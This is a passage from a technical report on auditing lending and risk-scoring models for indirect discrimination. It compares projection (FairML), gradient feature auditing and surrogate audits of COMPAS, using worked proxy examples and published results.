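The gap in scores goes from 3.8 to −8.1 instead of to zero, and the influence of A rises from 3.61 to 70.8, even though the lender hasn't changed. Centring A before projecting fixes this. The slope is then 1.6, so projection lowers N by 0.8 in one group and raises it by 0.8 in the other, and both groups average 5.

An auditor can test a tool for this fault by adding a column that contains a 1 for everybody and that the model ignores. The column carries no information about anyone, so its influence should be zero. In the recoded example, the uncentred formula subtracts the full average of 5 from N, which moves every score by 10 points and gives the column an influence of 100.

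This offers another explanation for one of Pretto's results. Pretto used the package to audit a model that predicted income from the Adult census data. The model appeared to depend heavily on whether a person was white, male and born in the United States. A Shapley-based tool had ranked race and country of birth much lower, and Pretto concluded that their effects were probably hidden in other inputs. That may be right, but all three columns contain a 1 for most people in the data, so they resemble the column of ones, and uncentred projection could inflate their influence in the same way. Repeating the audit with centred columns would help to separate the two explanations.

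### A proxy that projection cannot find

Centring does not help with a proxy whose average is the same in both groups. Suppose a lender records an input W that is +1 or −1 with equal probability in group +1 and always 0 in group −1. If the lender approves everyone for whom |W|, the absolute value of W, exceeds 0.5, it approves everyone in group +1 and nobody in group −1.

W reveals each person's group perfectly, but it averages zero in both groups, so its covariance with A is zero. The slope is therefore zero, and projection leaves W unchanged. The model makes the same decisions as before, and the auditor reports that A has no influence. Comparing approval rates would have exposed the lender. Random replacement also finds the problem, because giving people random values of W brings both groups to 50 percent approval. Obscuring would have to alter W, because it makes an input's whole distribution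 the same in every group.

In 2017 Adebayo released FairML as a software package and demonstrated it on an imitation of the COMPAS criminal risk score. He acknowledged that projection does not account for non-linear dependence. His remedy is to add powers, logarithms, exponentials, sines and cosines of the inputs, as well as products of two inputs. This can work for an attribute with many values. For example, an input equal to the square of standardised age may be uncorrelated with age but exactly matches the squared term.

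Transforming a two-valued attribute cannot help. Any function of A takes at most two values, and a straight line passes through any two points, so the function equals a + bA for some constants a and b. Subtracting it from W does no more than subtracting A. Including the product of A and W does not help either, because Adebayo and Kagal's procedure adds the transformed columns to the data but then subtracts only the original attribute from each column, which leaves W unchanged. Projecting W off the product would erase W, because the two are equal here, and the auditor would see approvals collapse.

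### Three more rankings and an average

The thesis combines projection with three established methods for ranking inputs. All three work from a table of inputs and outputs, so the auditor does not need to query the model.

- **LASSO** fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs while limiting the total size of the weights, which pushes the weights of unimportant inputs to zero. It ranks inputs by the size of their weights. FairML repeats the fit on random samples of the data to make the ranking steadier.
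- **Random forest** trains a forest of decision trees to predict the outputs. An input ranks high if the trees rely on it for many people, or if shuffling its values makes their predictions much worse.
- **mRMR**, short for minimum redundancy, maximum relevance, uses mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another that also covers non-linear relationships. It picks inputs one at a time. Each candidate's score is its mutual information with the output minus its average mutual information with the inputs already picked.

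Adebayo included the random forest and mRMR because they can handle non-linear relationships, which projection and LASSO cannot. FairML puts each method's scores on a common scale from −100 to 100 and averages them into a combined ranking.

The methods measure different things. LASSO estimates direct influence. With a light penalty, its weights for the example lender are 2 for N, 1 for income and 0 for A. mRMR marks an input down for having proxies. It picks N first, and A is then redundant because N already reveals it. If the noise is normal, A shares slightly more information with N than with the lender's score, so A's mRMR score at the next step is negative.

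On a scale where the top input gets 100, projection scores the example lender's input A at 72 and income at 44, while LASSO scores A at 0 and income at 50. Averaging the two methods puts income ahead of A, 47 to 36, and drops A to last place. Adding mRMR would lower A's average further. Of the four methods, only projection is designed to detect what A contributes through other inputs, and the other three can outweigh it in the average.

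### Simulations with independent inputs

To test FairML, Adebayo generated more than 10,000 artificial models. Each was a weighted sum of 20 inputs, with weights drawn at random between 1 and 50, plus up to 10 inputs with a weight of zero. For each model, he drew 10,000 records, gave FairML the inputs and outputs, and compared its ranking of the inputs with their ranking by true weight.

The comparison used Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0. Without noise in the outputs, the combined ranking matched the true order, and it came very close with low and medium noise. All four methods did worse in the noisiest test. LASSO did best there by a small margin and beat the combined ranking. Adebayo suggested giving LASSO more weight in noisy conditions.

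Even the noisiest test added little noise. The noise had a variance of 100, while the output typically has a variance of about 17,000 with 20 weights between 1 and 50, so the noise made up less than 1 percent of that variance.

Adebayo also compared projection with and without permission to query the model. Without permission, FairML has to train an imitation of the model and run the altered data through it. Querying the real model improved projection's rank correlation by about 15 percent, which he attributed to the imitation's imperfections. The gain is plausible and gives regulators a useful argument for access to models.

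But the experiment could not test indirect influence. Adebayo drew every input independently of the others, so no input was a proxy for another. The slope between any two columns was close to zero, so projection subtracted almost nothing and gave nearly the same results as setting one column to zero at a time.

Projection would have lost points under this scoring if proxies had been present. The example lender's true weights rank the inputs N, income, A. Projection ranks them N, A, income, which gets two pairs right and one wrong and scores only 1/3. Setting each column to zero without projecting scores a perfect 1. Adebayo's scoring measures how well a method recovers direct influence, and his advice to rely on LASSO follows from that choice. Following the advice would make FairML less sensitive to redlining in an audit meant to detect it.

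### The audit of a European bank

Adebayo then applied FairML to a large European bank's data on 400,000 customers. He studied two of the bank's models, one that set credit card limits and one that estimated the chance of default. He imagined a regulator responding to complaints that the bank discriminated by sex. The inputs were income, age, assets, marital status, sex, employment and education, which became 13 columns when each category got its own column. He had the models' outputs but could not query the models.

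For credit limits, income came first in the combined ranking, followed by age and assets. For the chance of default, the top three were income, a college education and age. The columns for male and female came last in both. Adebayo concluded that the models gave little weight to sex and that an analyst would "ultimately absolve the bank of any wrongdoings". Adebayo and Kagal later presented a shorter version that used three ranking methods and concluded more cautiously that the credit limit model was "not overly dependent on gender".

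The results support the narrower claim that a customer's sex added little to predictions of the bank's outputs once income, age and the other features were known. Likewise, an auditor who fitted the example lender's scores using N, I and A would find that A adds nothing to the fit, although the lender approves 89 percent of one group and 11 percent of the other. In the bank's case, income ranked first for both models, and men and women have different average incomes in most countries. The audit does not establish how much of any difference in their credit limits came from income.

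The thesis does not report the average credit limit for men and for women, though the data included both sex and credit limit, so the averages would have been easy to calculate and compare. Adebayo argues that a gap between groups is an inadequate test, because a model can produce unequal results without discriminating, and that an auditor learns more from the weights a model puts on its inputs. A gap alone does not prove discrimination, but a low weight on sex does not rule it out either, and an auditor who does not report the gap cannot tell whether there is a difference to explain.

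Ranking last also doesn't show how little influence an input has. Sex could come last and still change a typical credit limit by 5 percent, if every other input changed it by more. Encoding sex as two columns, one for men and one for women, makes a low rank more likely, because a random forest can split the importance of the same information between them.

The separate male and female columns also cause a problem for projection. If each holds 1 for yes and 0 for no, no customer has a 1 in both, so their dot product is zero. Projecting out the male column then leaves the female column unchanged, and the model can still get every customer's sex from it. If the columns are centred first, they are perfectly negatively correlated, so projecting out one removes both.

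All of these rankings describe imitations of the bank's models, and the thesis gives no figure for how closely the imitations matched. The bank may also have used inputs that were missing from the table. When the example lender withheld N, the best-fitting formula gave A a weight it did not actually have, and a missing input could just as well hide a real one. Adebayo's simulations showed that projection works less well without queries, and those simulations were much simpler than a real bank.

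Two of the charts also appear to list an output among the inputs. One of the four credit limit charts includes the credit limit itself, in seventh place among 14 inputs, and one of the default charts includes "Default_pb", apparently the estimated probability of default, in fifth place. Neither appears in the thesis's list of inputs. If Adebayo had really used an output to predict itself, it should have come first and left almost nothing for the other inputs to explain. The middling positions suggest a mistake in preparing the charts more than a flaw that would overturn the results, but a regulator would want to know which it was before relying on them.

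Adebayo also misreads the negative mRMR scores for sex as meaning that sex had a negative effect on the bank's models. A negative mRMR score means that an input shares more information with the inputs already picked than with the output. For sex, that would be a reason to search the other inputs for proxies rather than to absolve the bank.

Adebayo recognises part of this gap. The thesis's plan for an ideal FairML adds a component that would map how the inputs depend on each other, so that an analyst could distinguish bias in the data from bias in the model. Adebayo also leaves the final judgement of fairness to people who know the case. The bank audit lacked the mapping component, and its conclusion went further than the rankings supported.

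### The package and later uses of projection

FairML is still available, but as a research prototype. Adebayo uploaded eight test versions within about an hour on 28 June 2017, and the last of them is still the newest. The download page carries a warning that the package may not be stable enough for production use. The most recent change to the code dates from May 2021, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, which also lists 14 open issues. An auditor using FairML today would need to test how it fills and centres columns before trusting the output.

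The same mathematics is now used to correct data as well as to audit models. The CorrelationRemover tool in the software library Fairlearn removes the correlation between a sensitive column and the other columns, while changing the others as little as possible in terms of squared error. Correlation measures how values vary around their averages, so the calculation includes centring. The library's guide demonstrates the tool on hospital records by removing the correlation between a column for African American patients and three others, including time spent in hospital.

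Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues (2023), in *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings*, used projection on chest X-rays. Neural networks turn each image into a list of numbers, and the researchers subtracted the part of those numbers that age, sex and race together could predict linearly. In one of two datasets, a simple model could identify a patient's sex with an AUC of 0.979 before projection and 0.507 after. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 amounts to guessing. Diagnostic performance fell by at most 1.39 percent, and on the other dataset it rose for one network.

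The researchers took this as evidence that the protected attributes could no longer be predicted directly from the data. But they tested only with linear models and close relatives such as logistic regression, which miss the same relationships that projection misses. A logistic regression predicting A from W would also have an AUC of 0.5, even though checking whether W is zero would reveal every person's group.

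## Gradient feature auditing: making groups look alike in the data

Projection removes only differences in group averages, so it missed the proxy W, which was +1 or −1 in one group and always 0 in the other. Gradient feature auditing, the method of Adler and colleagues, uses a stricter standard, under which an attribute counts as removed only when nobody can predict it from the remaining data. The auditor alters the other inputs to meet that standard, runs the model on the altered data without retraining it, and measures how much the model's performance falls.

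### Predicting the attribute

Ordinary accuracy is a poor test of whether someone can predict an attribute. If 90 percent of applicants belong to one group, guessing that group every time is right 90 percent of the time but uses no information about anyone. Adler and colleagues use the balanced error rate instead, which averages the error rates within the groups. For two groups:

Balanced error rate = (share of group 1 misclassified + share of group 2 misclassified) / 2

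Always guessing the larger group is right for everyone in it and wrong for everyone else, which gives an error of 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. For the example lender, guessing each applicant's group from the sign of N gives an error of about 0.09. Adler and colleagues suggest requiring an error above 0.5 when there are two groups. No data can meet that requirement, because always guessing the same group gives exactly 0.5. An auditor can require at most that no predictor has an error below 0.5.

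The influence of an attribute is then the accuracy that the model loses:

Indirect influence = accuracy on the original data − accuracy on the data with the attribute removed

The auditor should alter the data as little as possible, because changes unrelated to the attribute may reduce the model's accuracy.

### Matching the groups

The procedure for altering the data, obscuring, comes from Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, who designed it to repair training data. For a numerical input it works as follows:

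1. Find each person's percentile within their own group.
2. Look up the value at that percentile in every group and take the median of those values. With two groups, this is the midpoint.
3. Give the person that value.

Everyone keeps their rank within their own group, but all groups now share the median distribution. Feldman and colleagues proved that no other shared distribution requires less total movement of values, counting each group equally.

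They illustrate this with invented SAT scores. Women average 550 with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. After obscuring, both groups average 475 with a standard deviation of 75. A woman who scored 750 and a man who scored 500 were both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both scores become 625.

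Projection would give both groups the same average of 475 but leave their spreads at 100 and 50. If a university then admitted everyone above 600, it would take about 11 percent of the women and fewer than 1 percent of the men. After obscuring, it would take about 5 percent of each group.

The two methods give the same result for the example lender because the noise has the same spread in both groups. Every percentile of N is 1.6 higher in group +1, so obscuring lowers N by 0.8 in that group and raises it by 0.8 in group −1. It shifts income by 0.3 in the same way. The score of the applicant with N = 0.5 and I = −0.2 again drops from 0.8 to −1.1, and the average squared change in the score is again 3.61.

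Categories such as "renter" and "owner" have no order and therefore no percentiles, so the auditor uses each category's median share across the groups as the target. If 60 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other rent, the target is 40 percent. A third of the renters in the first group become owners, and a quarter of the owners in the second become renters. An algorithm finds the smallest set of changes that reaches the target and assigns any people left over to a category at random. The choice of which renters become owners is arbitrary, so the results describe groups and not particular people.

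Obscuring detects the proxy W whether the auditor treats it as a number or as a category, because half of all decisions change in both cases. If the auditor treats W as a number, it becomes −0.5 or +0.5 in both groups. The lender approves only people for whom |W| exceeds 0.5, so everyone in group +1 loses their approval. If the auditor treats W as a category, it becomes 0 for half of group +1, and they lose their approval. It becomes +1 or −1 for half of group −1, and they gain approval.

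The choice between obscuring a column as a number or as a category matters more for the protected attribute's own column. The projection audit missed the second lender, which scored applicants by 2N + I − 1.9A, when the auditor set A to zero. Obscuring A as a number also sets it to zero, because zero is the midpoint of +1 and −1. Obscuring it as a category gives half of each group the label +1 and half the label −1, and the measured influence is then 3.61.

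If the attribute under test is numeric, such as age, the auditor first sorts its values into bins and treats each bin as a group. Adler and colleagues set the bin width with the Freedman–Diaconis rule, which uses the number of records and the spread of the middle half of the values.

### Removing an attribute in steps

The word "gradient" in the method's name refers to partial removal. The auditor chooses a level λ between 0 and 1 and moves each value only part of the way:

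New value = (1 − λ) × original value + λ × fully obscured value

Adler and colleagues ran each model at values of λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and plotted its accuracy. At λ = 0.5, the example lender's disparity falls from 3.8 to 1.9, and its approval rates move from 89 and 11 percent to 73 and 27 percent.

Decisions from models with sharp cut-offs may change much more suddenly. When the auditor treats W as a number, its absolute value in group +1 stays above 0.5 until λ reaches 1. An auditor who stopped at λ = 0.9 would see no change in any decision.

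### Accuracy and consistency

Adler and colleagues first measured influence as lost accuracy, comparing predictions with the outcomes in the data. This worked badly on the German credit data, which describe 1,000 people by 20 inputs and label each person as a good or bad credit risk. The method ranked the inputs in an arbitrary order, and the researchers suspected their models were too poor to audit this way.

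Suppose obscuring an input reverses 20 percent of a model's decisions, spread evenly over right and wrong ones. A model that was right 90 percent of the time loses 18 correct decisions per hundred and gains 2, so its accuracy falls by 16 points. A model that was right 60 percent of the time loses 12 and gains 8, so its accuracy falls by only 4 points, even though the input affected just as many people.

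The remedy is to measure consistency, the share of predictions that stay the same as on the original data. Consistency starts at 100 percent for any model, however inaccurate. Under this measure, the ranking of inputs was fairly stable across the German credit models, with credit amount, checking account status and existing credits in the top three places for every model. Consistency also helped with a neural network trained on the Adult census data, whose accuracy had at first risen as the researchers obscured some inputs.

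Consistency also suits outside auditors, who often don't know the true outcomes. Obscuring A changes 39 percent of the example lender's decisions, so its consistency is about 61 percent.

The researchers' software package, *Black Box Auditing and Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact*, doesn't measure consistency by default. It also trains its own model on the data, so an auditor who wants to test someone else's model has to write code to connect that model to the package.

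### Duplicate columns

To check that the method finds proxies, Adler and colleagues built a larger version of the toy case in the first section, with 6,000 items split equally between two classes. Each item had five columns. Three carried the same information: the row number, its double and its negative, here called Row, Double and Negative. The fourth column was random and the fifth was constant.

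They compared their method with GoldenEye, the shuffling technique of Henelius and colleagues, which measures the share of predictions that stay the same. In the table, 1 means no predictions changed and 0.5 means the model did no better than guessing.

| Column | GoldenEye, decision tree | GoldenEye, support vector machine | Obscuring, decision tree | Obscuring, support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
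| Row | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Double | 1.0 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Negative | 1.0 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Constant | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Random | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The decision tree uses only Row, and GoldenEye correctly reports this. Obscuring shows that the tree depends just as much on information that Double and Negative also contain. The support vector machine spreads its weight over all three columns, so shuffling any one of them changes only about 13 percent of predictions. An auditor who relied on GoldenEye could conclude that no column mattered much, even though the model cannot make useful predictions without the information the three columns share.

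Obscuring gave the random column an influence of 0.04 for the tree, when it should have had none. Adler and colleagues' explanation is that a model could use random values to memorise individual rows. The tree ignores the column, so that can't be the reason here.

Sampling error is more likely. The auditor sorts the random column into bins, and by chance the row numbers are slightly higher in some bins than in others. Obscuring evens out these differences and pushes some rows across the tree's dividing line. If the random values were spread evenly, the test set of 2,000 items would form about 13 bins, and chance would move roughly 3 percent of items across the line. An influence of a few hundredths may therefore be due to chance. An auditor can find the noise level by adding a random column and auditing it with the rest.

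The experiment also addressed an objection to testing a model on data unlike its training data. Feldman and colleagues had trained models on obscured data, which an outside auditor can't do. Adler and colleagues tried both approaches on the five columns and found that full removal reduced accuracy by nearly the same amount in each.

### Race and sex in the census data

For a more realistic comparison, Adler and colleagues trained a decision tree to predict income from the Adult data and audited all 14 inputs. They also measured how well each input could be predicted from the others, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The table shows the results for half of the inputs.

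| Input | GoldenEye | Obscuring (consistency) | Predictability from other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital gain | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Education | 0.98 | 0.65 | 1.0 |
| Education, as a number | 0.92 | 0.65 | 1.0 |
| Marital status | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Family relationship | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Sex | 1.0 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Race | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.25 |

Shuffling sex or race changed almost none of the tree's predictions. Removing the information about sex from all inputs changed 13 percent of the predictions, and removing the information about race changed 8 percent. An auditor who used only GoldenEye would have reported that neither sex nor race influenced the predictions.

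The two education columns are the best check on the method because they record the same information, one in words and the other in numbers. Obscuring correctly gives them the same score, while GoldenEye scores them differently. Obscuring also gives similar scores to marital status and family relationship, which are close but imperfect proxies for each other. GoldenEye ranks marital status first among all inputs and family relationship near the bottom.

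Sex and race still have the lowest influence of all 14 inputs under obscuring, but the size of their influence changes, which a ranking would not show.

The measured influence of race also depends on how the method chooses its target. The data divide people into five racial groups, and the target at each percentile is the median of the five groups' values, which counts each group equally regardless of size. White people make up about 85 percent of the data, but obscuring still moves their values to that median. A target that weighted groups by size would alter far fewer records and might give race a lower influence.

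There is also reason for caution about capital gain's first-place ranking. About nine in ten people in the data have no capital gain, so the middle half of the values has no spread and the Freedman–Diaconis rule gives a bin width of zero. The score then depends on how the software handles a zero width.

### Agreement with a direct audit

Adler and colleagues also compared their rankings with a direct audit. They trained a decision tree to imitate each model and scored each input by how often it lay on a record's path through the tree. Across three datasets, the two kinds of ranking had a correlation of 0.413 (95 percent confidence interval 0.115 to 0.658), where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

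One of the three datasets described 38,624 prisoners whom 15 American states released in 1994. The models predicted whether each would be arrested again within three years. The audit ranked the features' influence similarly for all three types of model, with prior arrests, age at release and time served at the top in each. Sex, alcohol abuse, drug abuse and infractions in prison came last.

The prisoner audit gives no figure for race. Adler and colleagues prepared the data in the same way as an earlier study, in which the researchers deliberately left out race, according to Johndrow and Lum's *An algorithm for removing sensitive information* (2017). An auditor who knew each prisoner's race could still have obscured the other inputs with respect to it, since the method doesn't require the model to receive race as an input.

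The later journal version replaced the prisoner data with records of chemistry experiments, and the correlation fell to 0.263, with an interval from 0.128 to 0.387. Adler and colleagues say in both versions that their method "closely matches" a direct audit overall. Neither version's correlation is high enough to support that, and a close match would be a bad sign anyway, because a method for finding indirect influence ought to disagree with a direct audit wherever there are strong proxies.

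On the Adult data, the two audits disagreed most about marital status, education, race, age and capital gain. Adler and colleagues suggest that they disagreed because the other inputs contain the same information. This explanation fits education and marital status, but the other inputs predict race and capital gain poorly, so something else must explain part of the disagreement.

### Two coin flips

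Obscuring treats inputs one at a time, so it can miss a proxy formed by several inputs together. Suppose a lender records two inputs, U and V. U is a fair coin flip, +1 or −1. V equals U for everyone in group +1 and −U for everyone in group −1. The lender approves an applicant if U and V match, so it approves everyone in group +1 and nobody in group −1.

Half of each group has U = +1, and half of each group has V = +1. Neither input alone predicts the group, but their product equals A for every applicant. The auditor compares the distribution of U in the two groups, finds it identical and leaves U unchanged, then does the same with V. The model therefore receives the original data, no decision changes, and the measured influence is zero.

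The lender's data fail Adler and colleagues' own standard, because anyone who multiplies U by V can predict the group with a balanced error rate of 0. The fault lies in the procedure, which works on one feature at a time. The researchers acknowledge that they therefore "cannot guarantee that all influence can be removed".

An auditor can check for the problem by training a flexible model to predict the attribute from the obscured data. If the model's balanced error rate is well below 0.5, the audit has missed information about the attribute that remains in the data. The model needs to be flexible because no weighted sum of U and V can reproduce their product.

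Other methods in this report easily detect the lender's discrimination. Comparing approval rates is enough to reveal it, and randomly replacing U's values brings both groups to 50 percent approval. GoldenEye can also detect that U and V interact. *Finding Statistically Significant Attribute Interactions* (2016) describes how it can shuffle columns within each class while keeping chosen columns together. Shuffling U and V separately among the approved applicants would break half of the matches, while shuffling them as a pair would change nothing. This difference reveals the interaction but not its connection with the protected attribute.

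Johndrow and Lum proposed a direct repair that adjusts the inputs in sequence. The auditor adjusts the first input for the group, the second for the group and the adjusted first input, and so on. Here U stays unchanged. Group and U together determine V, so the adjustment replaces V with a fresh coin flip. Half of the applicants in each group then have matching inputs, and half of all decisions change.

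In a simulation with 10,000 records, Johndrow and Lum generated a second input whose link to the first depended on the group. Adjusting the two inputs separately brought the groups' predictions closer together, but one group still had many more very high predictions. Adjusting them in sequence, each given the earlier ones, made the two groups' distributions of predictions nearly identical. This requires a good statistical model of each input given all the earlier ones, which is hard to build when there are many inputs.

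*Disentangling Influence* (Marx, Phillips and colleagues, 2019), whose authors include three of the original method's creators, uses neural networks for this. One network compresses each person's inputs into a code, a second tries to predict the attribute from the code, and a third rebuilds the inputs from the code and the attribute. Training continues until the third network can rebuild the inputs accurately but the code no longer helps the second predict the attribute. The auditor can then change one person's attribute, rebuild their inputs and see how their score changes, which obscuring does not allow.

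Marx and colleagues' method also reports how well the guesser can still predict the attribute, so an auditor can see when information about it remains. On the Adult data, some information remained for inputs with rare values. They found that most influences clustered near zero under the older method and varied more under their own. They consider this an advantage, but nobody knows the true influences in census data, so more variation could also mean more error.

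Lenders that screen inputs individually can still miss combinations that reveal group membership. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a test that flags an input if any range of its values contains an unusually high share of one group. The test finds concentrations that correlations miss. But Sharma acknowledges that several inputs can each pass it "and still reveal Z jointly", where Z is group membership, and would compare outcomes between groups to catch them. Sharma works for the lending company Upstart, which funded the research and has applied for patents on the method.

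### What lost accuracy measures

Even if obscuring removed all information about an attribute and nothing else, the loss of accuracy might not measure discrimination. Income differs between the example lender's groups, so removing A also removes part of each applicant's income. Of the 1.9 points by which every score moves, 1.6 come from the neighbourhood score and 0.3 from income. An auditor who thinks lenders should be allowed to use income could obscure only N, which lowers the influence of A from 3.61 to 1.6² = 2.56, but the method does not determine which figure is right.

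Feldman and colleagues' experiments show how much obscuring can reduce performance. They measured performance as 1 minus the balanced error rate, so 50 percent is no better than guessing. Fully obscuring sex in the Adult data reduced performance from about 74 to 72 percent. In the German credit data, removing information about whether a person was older or younger than 25 reduced it from about 72 to 50 percent. This larger drop probably occurred because obscuring destroyed legitimate information about credit risk. Treating the lost accuracy as a measure of discrimination would imply that every useful prediction about these borrowers was age discrimination.

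The loss also depends on how the researcher removes the information. Sharma tested a model that predicted income in California, where low schooling was a proxy for one racial category. Deleting schooling reduced the model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. Adjusting schooling to weaken its link with race avoided between 51 and 89 percent of that loss, depending on the strength of the adjustment.

Bias in the recorded outcomes also affects accuracy. If past decisions were discriminatory, a model that copies them will look accurate, and Feldman and colleagues note that lower accuracy may then be desirable. But a model that predicts fairly recorded outcomes could lose just as much accuracy because the groups really differ. Consistency doesn't use the recorded outcomes, but it counts every changed decision equally, whether or not the original decision was justified.

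Neither measure shows which group benefits. A lender that scored applicants by −(2N + I) would favour group −1, but A would have the same influence of 3.61. To find out, the auditor has to compare the decisions for each group before and after obscuring. For the example lender, 39 percent of group +1 lose approval and 39 percent of group −1 gain it.

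## COMPAS: auditing an imitation of the model

Random replacement, projection and obscuring all require running the hidden model on altered records. Outside researchers could not do that with COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts and jails use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They had only a table of past defendants and their scores, so they trained surrogate models, which are simpler models that imitate a hidden model's scores, and audited those.

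COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is software made by Northpointe, which now trades as equivant. It uses criminal records and questionnaire answers to produce risk scores from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Severson (2026), in *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, reports that hundreds of American jurisdictions use it. Northpointe has published which variables enter each risk score but keeps their weights secret.

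### ProPublica's data and regression

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, and released its data, which later auditors reused. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014 through a public records request. They kept the 11,757 assessed before trial and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75 percent of the matches were wrong.

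The main analysis covered 6,172 defendants, of whom 3,175 were Black and 2,103 white. White defendants' scores clustered at the low end of the scale, while Black defendants' scores were spread evenly across it. The reporters fitted a logistic regression to see whether other differences between the groups explained this. It predicted whether COMPAS would rate a person medium or high risk instead of low, based on race, sex, age band, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge, and whether the person reoffended within two years.

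ProPublica concluded that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely than comparable white defendants to get a medium or high score. That figure applies to one kind of defendant, a man aged 25 to 45 who is charged with a felony, has no prior offences and does not reoffend. In the regression, his chance of a medium or high score is 18 percent if he is white and 26 percent if he is Black. With five prior offences, the chances are 45 and 57 percent, so the relative difference falls to 26 percent.

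ProPublica included later reoffending in its regression to compare defendants with the same outcome. Any reoffending came after COMPAS scored them, so it cannot have affected their scores. The regression therefore tests whether similar people received different scores, but it is a poor reconstruction of how COMPAS calculates them.

### FairML's demonstration

Adebayo trained a logistic regression on the same columns, including race and later reoffending, as a surrogate for COMPAS. He then used FairML to audit the surrogate by projecting out one input at a time. The surrogate labels each person low or higher risk, so each FairML score is the share of the 6,172 defendants whose label changed, with a sign for the direction.

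| Input | Weight in ProPublica's regression | FairML score |
|---|---|---|
| Number of prior offences | 0.27 per offence | 0.36 |
| African American | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Reoffended within two years | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Age under 25 | 1.31 | 0.15 |
| Age over 45 | −1.36 | −0.01 |
| Native American | 1.39 | 0.0005 |

Being African American ranked second in influence under FairML, but well below age and later reoffending in ProPublica's regression. Adebayo wrote that accounting for correlated inputs would "strengthen ProPublica's claim of bias against African Americans".

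Much of the change in rank arises because a regression weight describes the effect on one person who has a characteristic, while FairML counts changes across everyone. Being Native American has the largest weight in the regression, but removing that column changed the labels of only three people because so few defendants were Native American. About half of the defendants were Black, so removing the column for being Black could change many more labels. FairML also did not centre the columns, which may have distorted the scores.

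### Comparing two transparent models

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Distill-and-Compare*, proposed a method for auditors who have a table of scores and real outcomes but cannot query the model. It uses additive models, which give each input its own curve and add up the results:

Prediction = constant + curve for age + curve for prior offences + ...

The curves can take any shape, and the auditor can add terms for pairs of inputs. For yes-or-no outcomes, the sum is converted into a probability. The method works as follows:

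1. Check whether the hidden scores rise in a straight line with the log-odds of the outcome (the scale on which a logistic regression adds up its inputs). If not, stretch or compress the scores until they do.
2. Train an additive surrogate to predict the scores from the available inputs.
3. Train a second additive model on the same people and inputs to predict what actually happened to them. This is the outcome model.
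4. For each input, subtract the outcome model's curve from the surrogate's. A positive difference means that the surrogate assigns more risk than the outcomes support.
5. Repeat the training on many random splits of the data to put 95 percent error bars around the curves and their difference.

The researchers include race and sex in both models, even if the hidden model does not use them, to see what the surrogate learns from them. They chose additive models because they can subtract one model's curves from the other's, and there is no obvious way to do the same with neural networks.

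They first tested the method on models whose inputs were known. One was a simple formula for judging whether someone stopped by New York police had a weapon. It gave 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in clothing. Using 126,457 stops and 40 inputs, the surrogate recovered these weights and gave every other input a weight of zero.

The second test used the Chicago Police Department's score for a person's risk of being involved in a shooting, as a victim or an offender. The city released 16 inputs and said the score used eight of them. The surrogate gave weight to those eight and almost none to the others, which included race and sex. The outcome model used the other eight, so they contained information about shootings that the police score left out.

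Tan and colleagues argue that a flat curve for race also indicates that a hidden model is free of racial bias. The example lender is a counterexample, because its curve for A would be flat despite the disparity of 3.8. The Chicago result supports the police's statement that race was not an input, but it does not rule out a racial disparity in the scores.

The researchers studied loans that Lending Club, an online lender, issued from 2007 to 2011. Having a mortgage raised the risk of default more for loans from 2007 and 2008, around the time of the housing crisis, than for later ones. The pattern was much weaker in Lending Club's ratings. Tan and colleagues suggest that the company updated its model slowly. Hindsight could explain some of the difference, because the outcome model learned from defaults that the lender could not yet have seen.

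For COMPAS, the surrogate and the outcome model agreed closely on prior offences and on ages from 20 to 70. They disagreed on three points:

- The surrogate assigned African Americans more risk, and white defendants less, than their reoffending supported.
- It assigned women too much risk and men too little.
- It gave defendants aged 18 and 19 a low risk, although the outcome model put the youngest defendants at the highest risk.

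The finding about the youngest defendants is the least certain, because only 3 percent of the sample were between 18 and 20. Tan and colleagues also caution that past racial discrimination may have biased the outcomes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the outcome model overstates their risk, and the true gap between score and conduct is larger than the audit's estimate.

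### Inputs the auditor lacks

The COMPAS surrogates were poor imitations. On a scale from 1 to 10, they typically missed the real score by about 2 points, whether the researchers used a weighted sum, an additive model or a random forest. More records of the same kind would have helped little, since adding 3,000 people to the training data only reduced the error from 2.0 to 1.98, and training on just 1,000 people only raised it to 2.1.

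Tan and colleagues suspected that inputs were missing and devised a test. If the hidden model uses an input that also predicts the outcome, and the auditor's data lack it, both of the auditor's models should make larger errors on the same people. The correlation between the two sets of errors was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores. They concluded that ProPublica's data probably lacked important inputs that COMPAS used.

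Other evidence confirms this. Northpointe told ProPublica that its formula included education and whether a defendant had a job, neither of which is in the data. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, compared the data with COMPAS's documentation and could calculate all four items on criminal involvement, but none of the 12 on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse.

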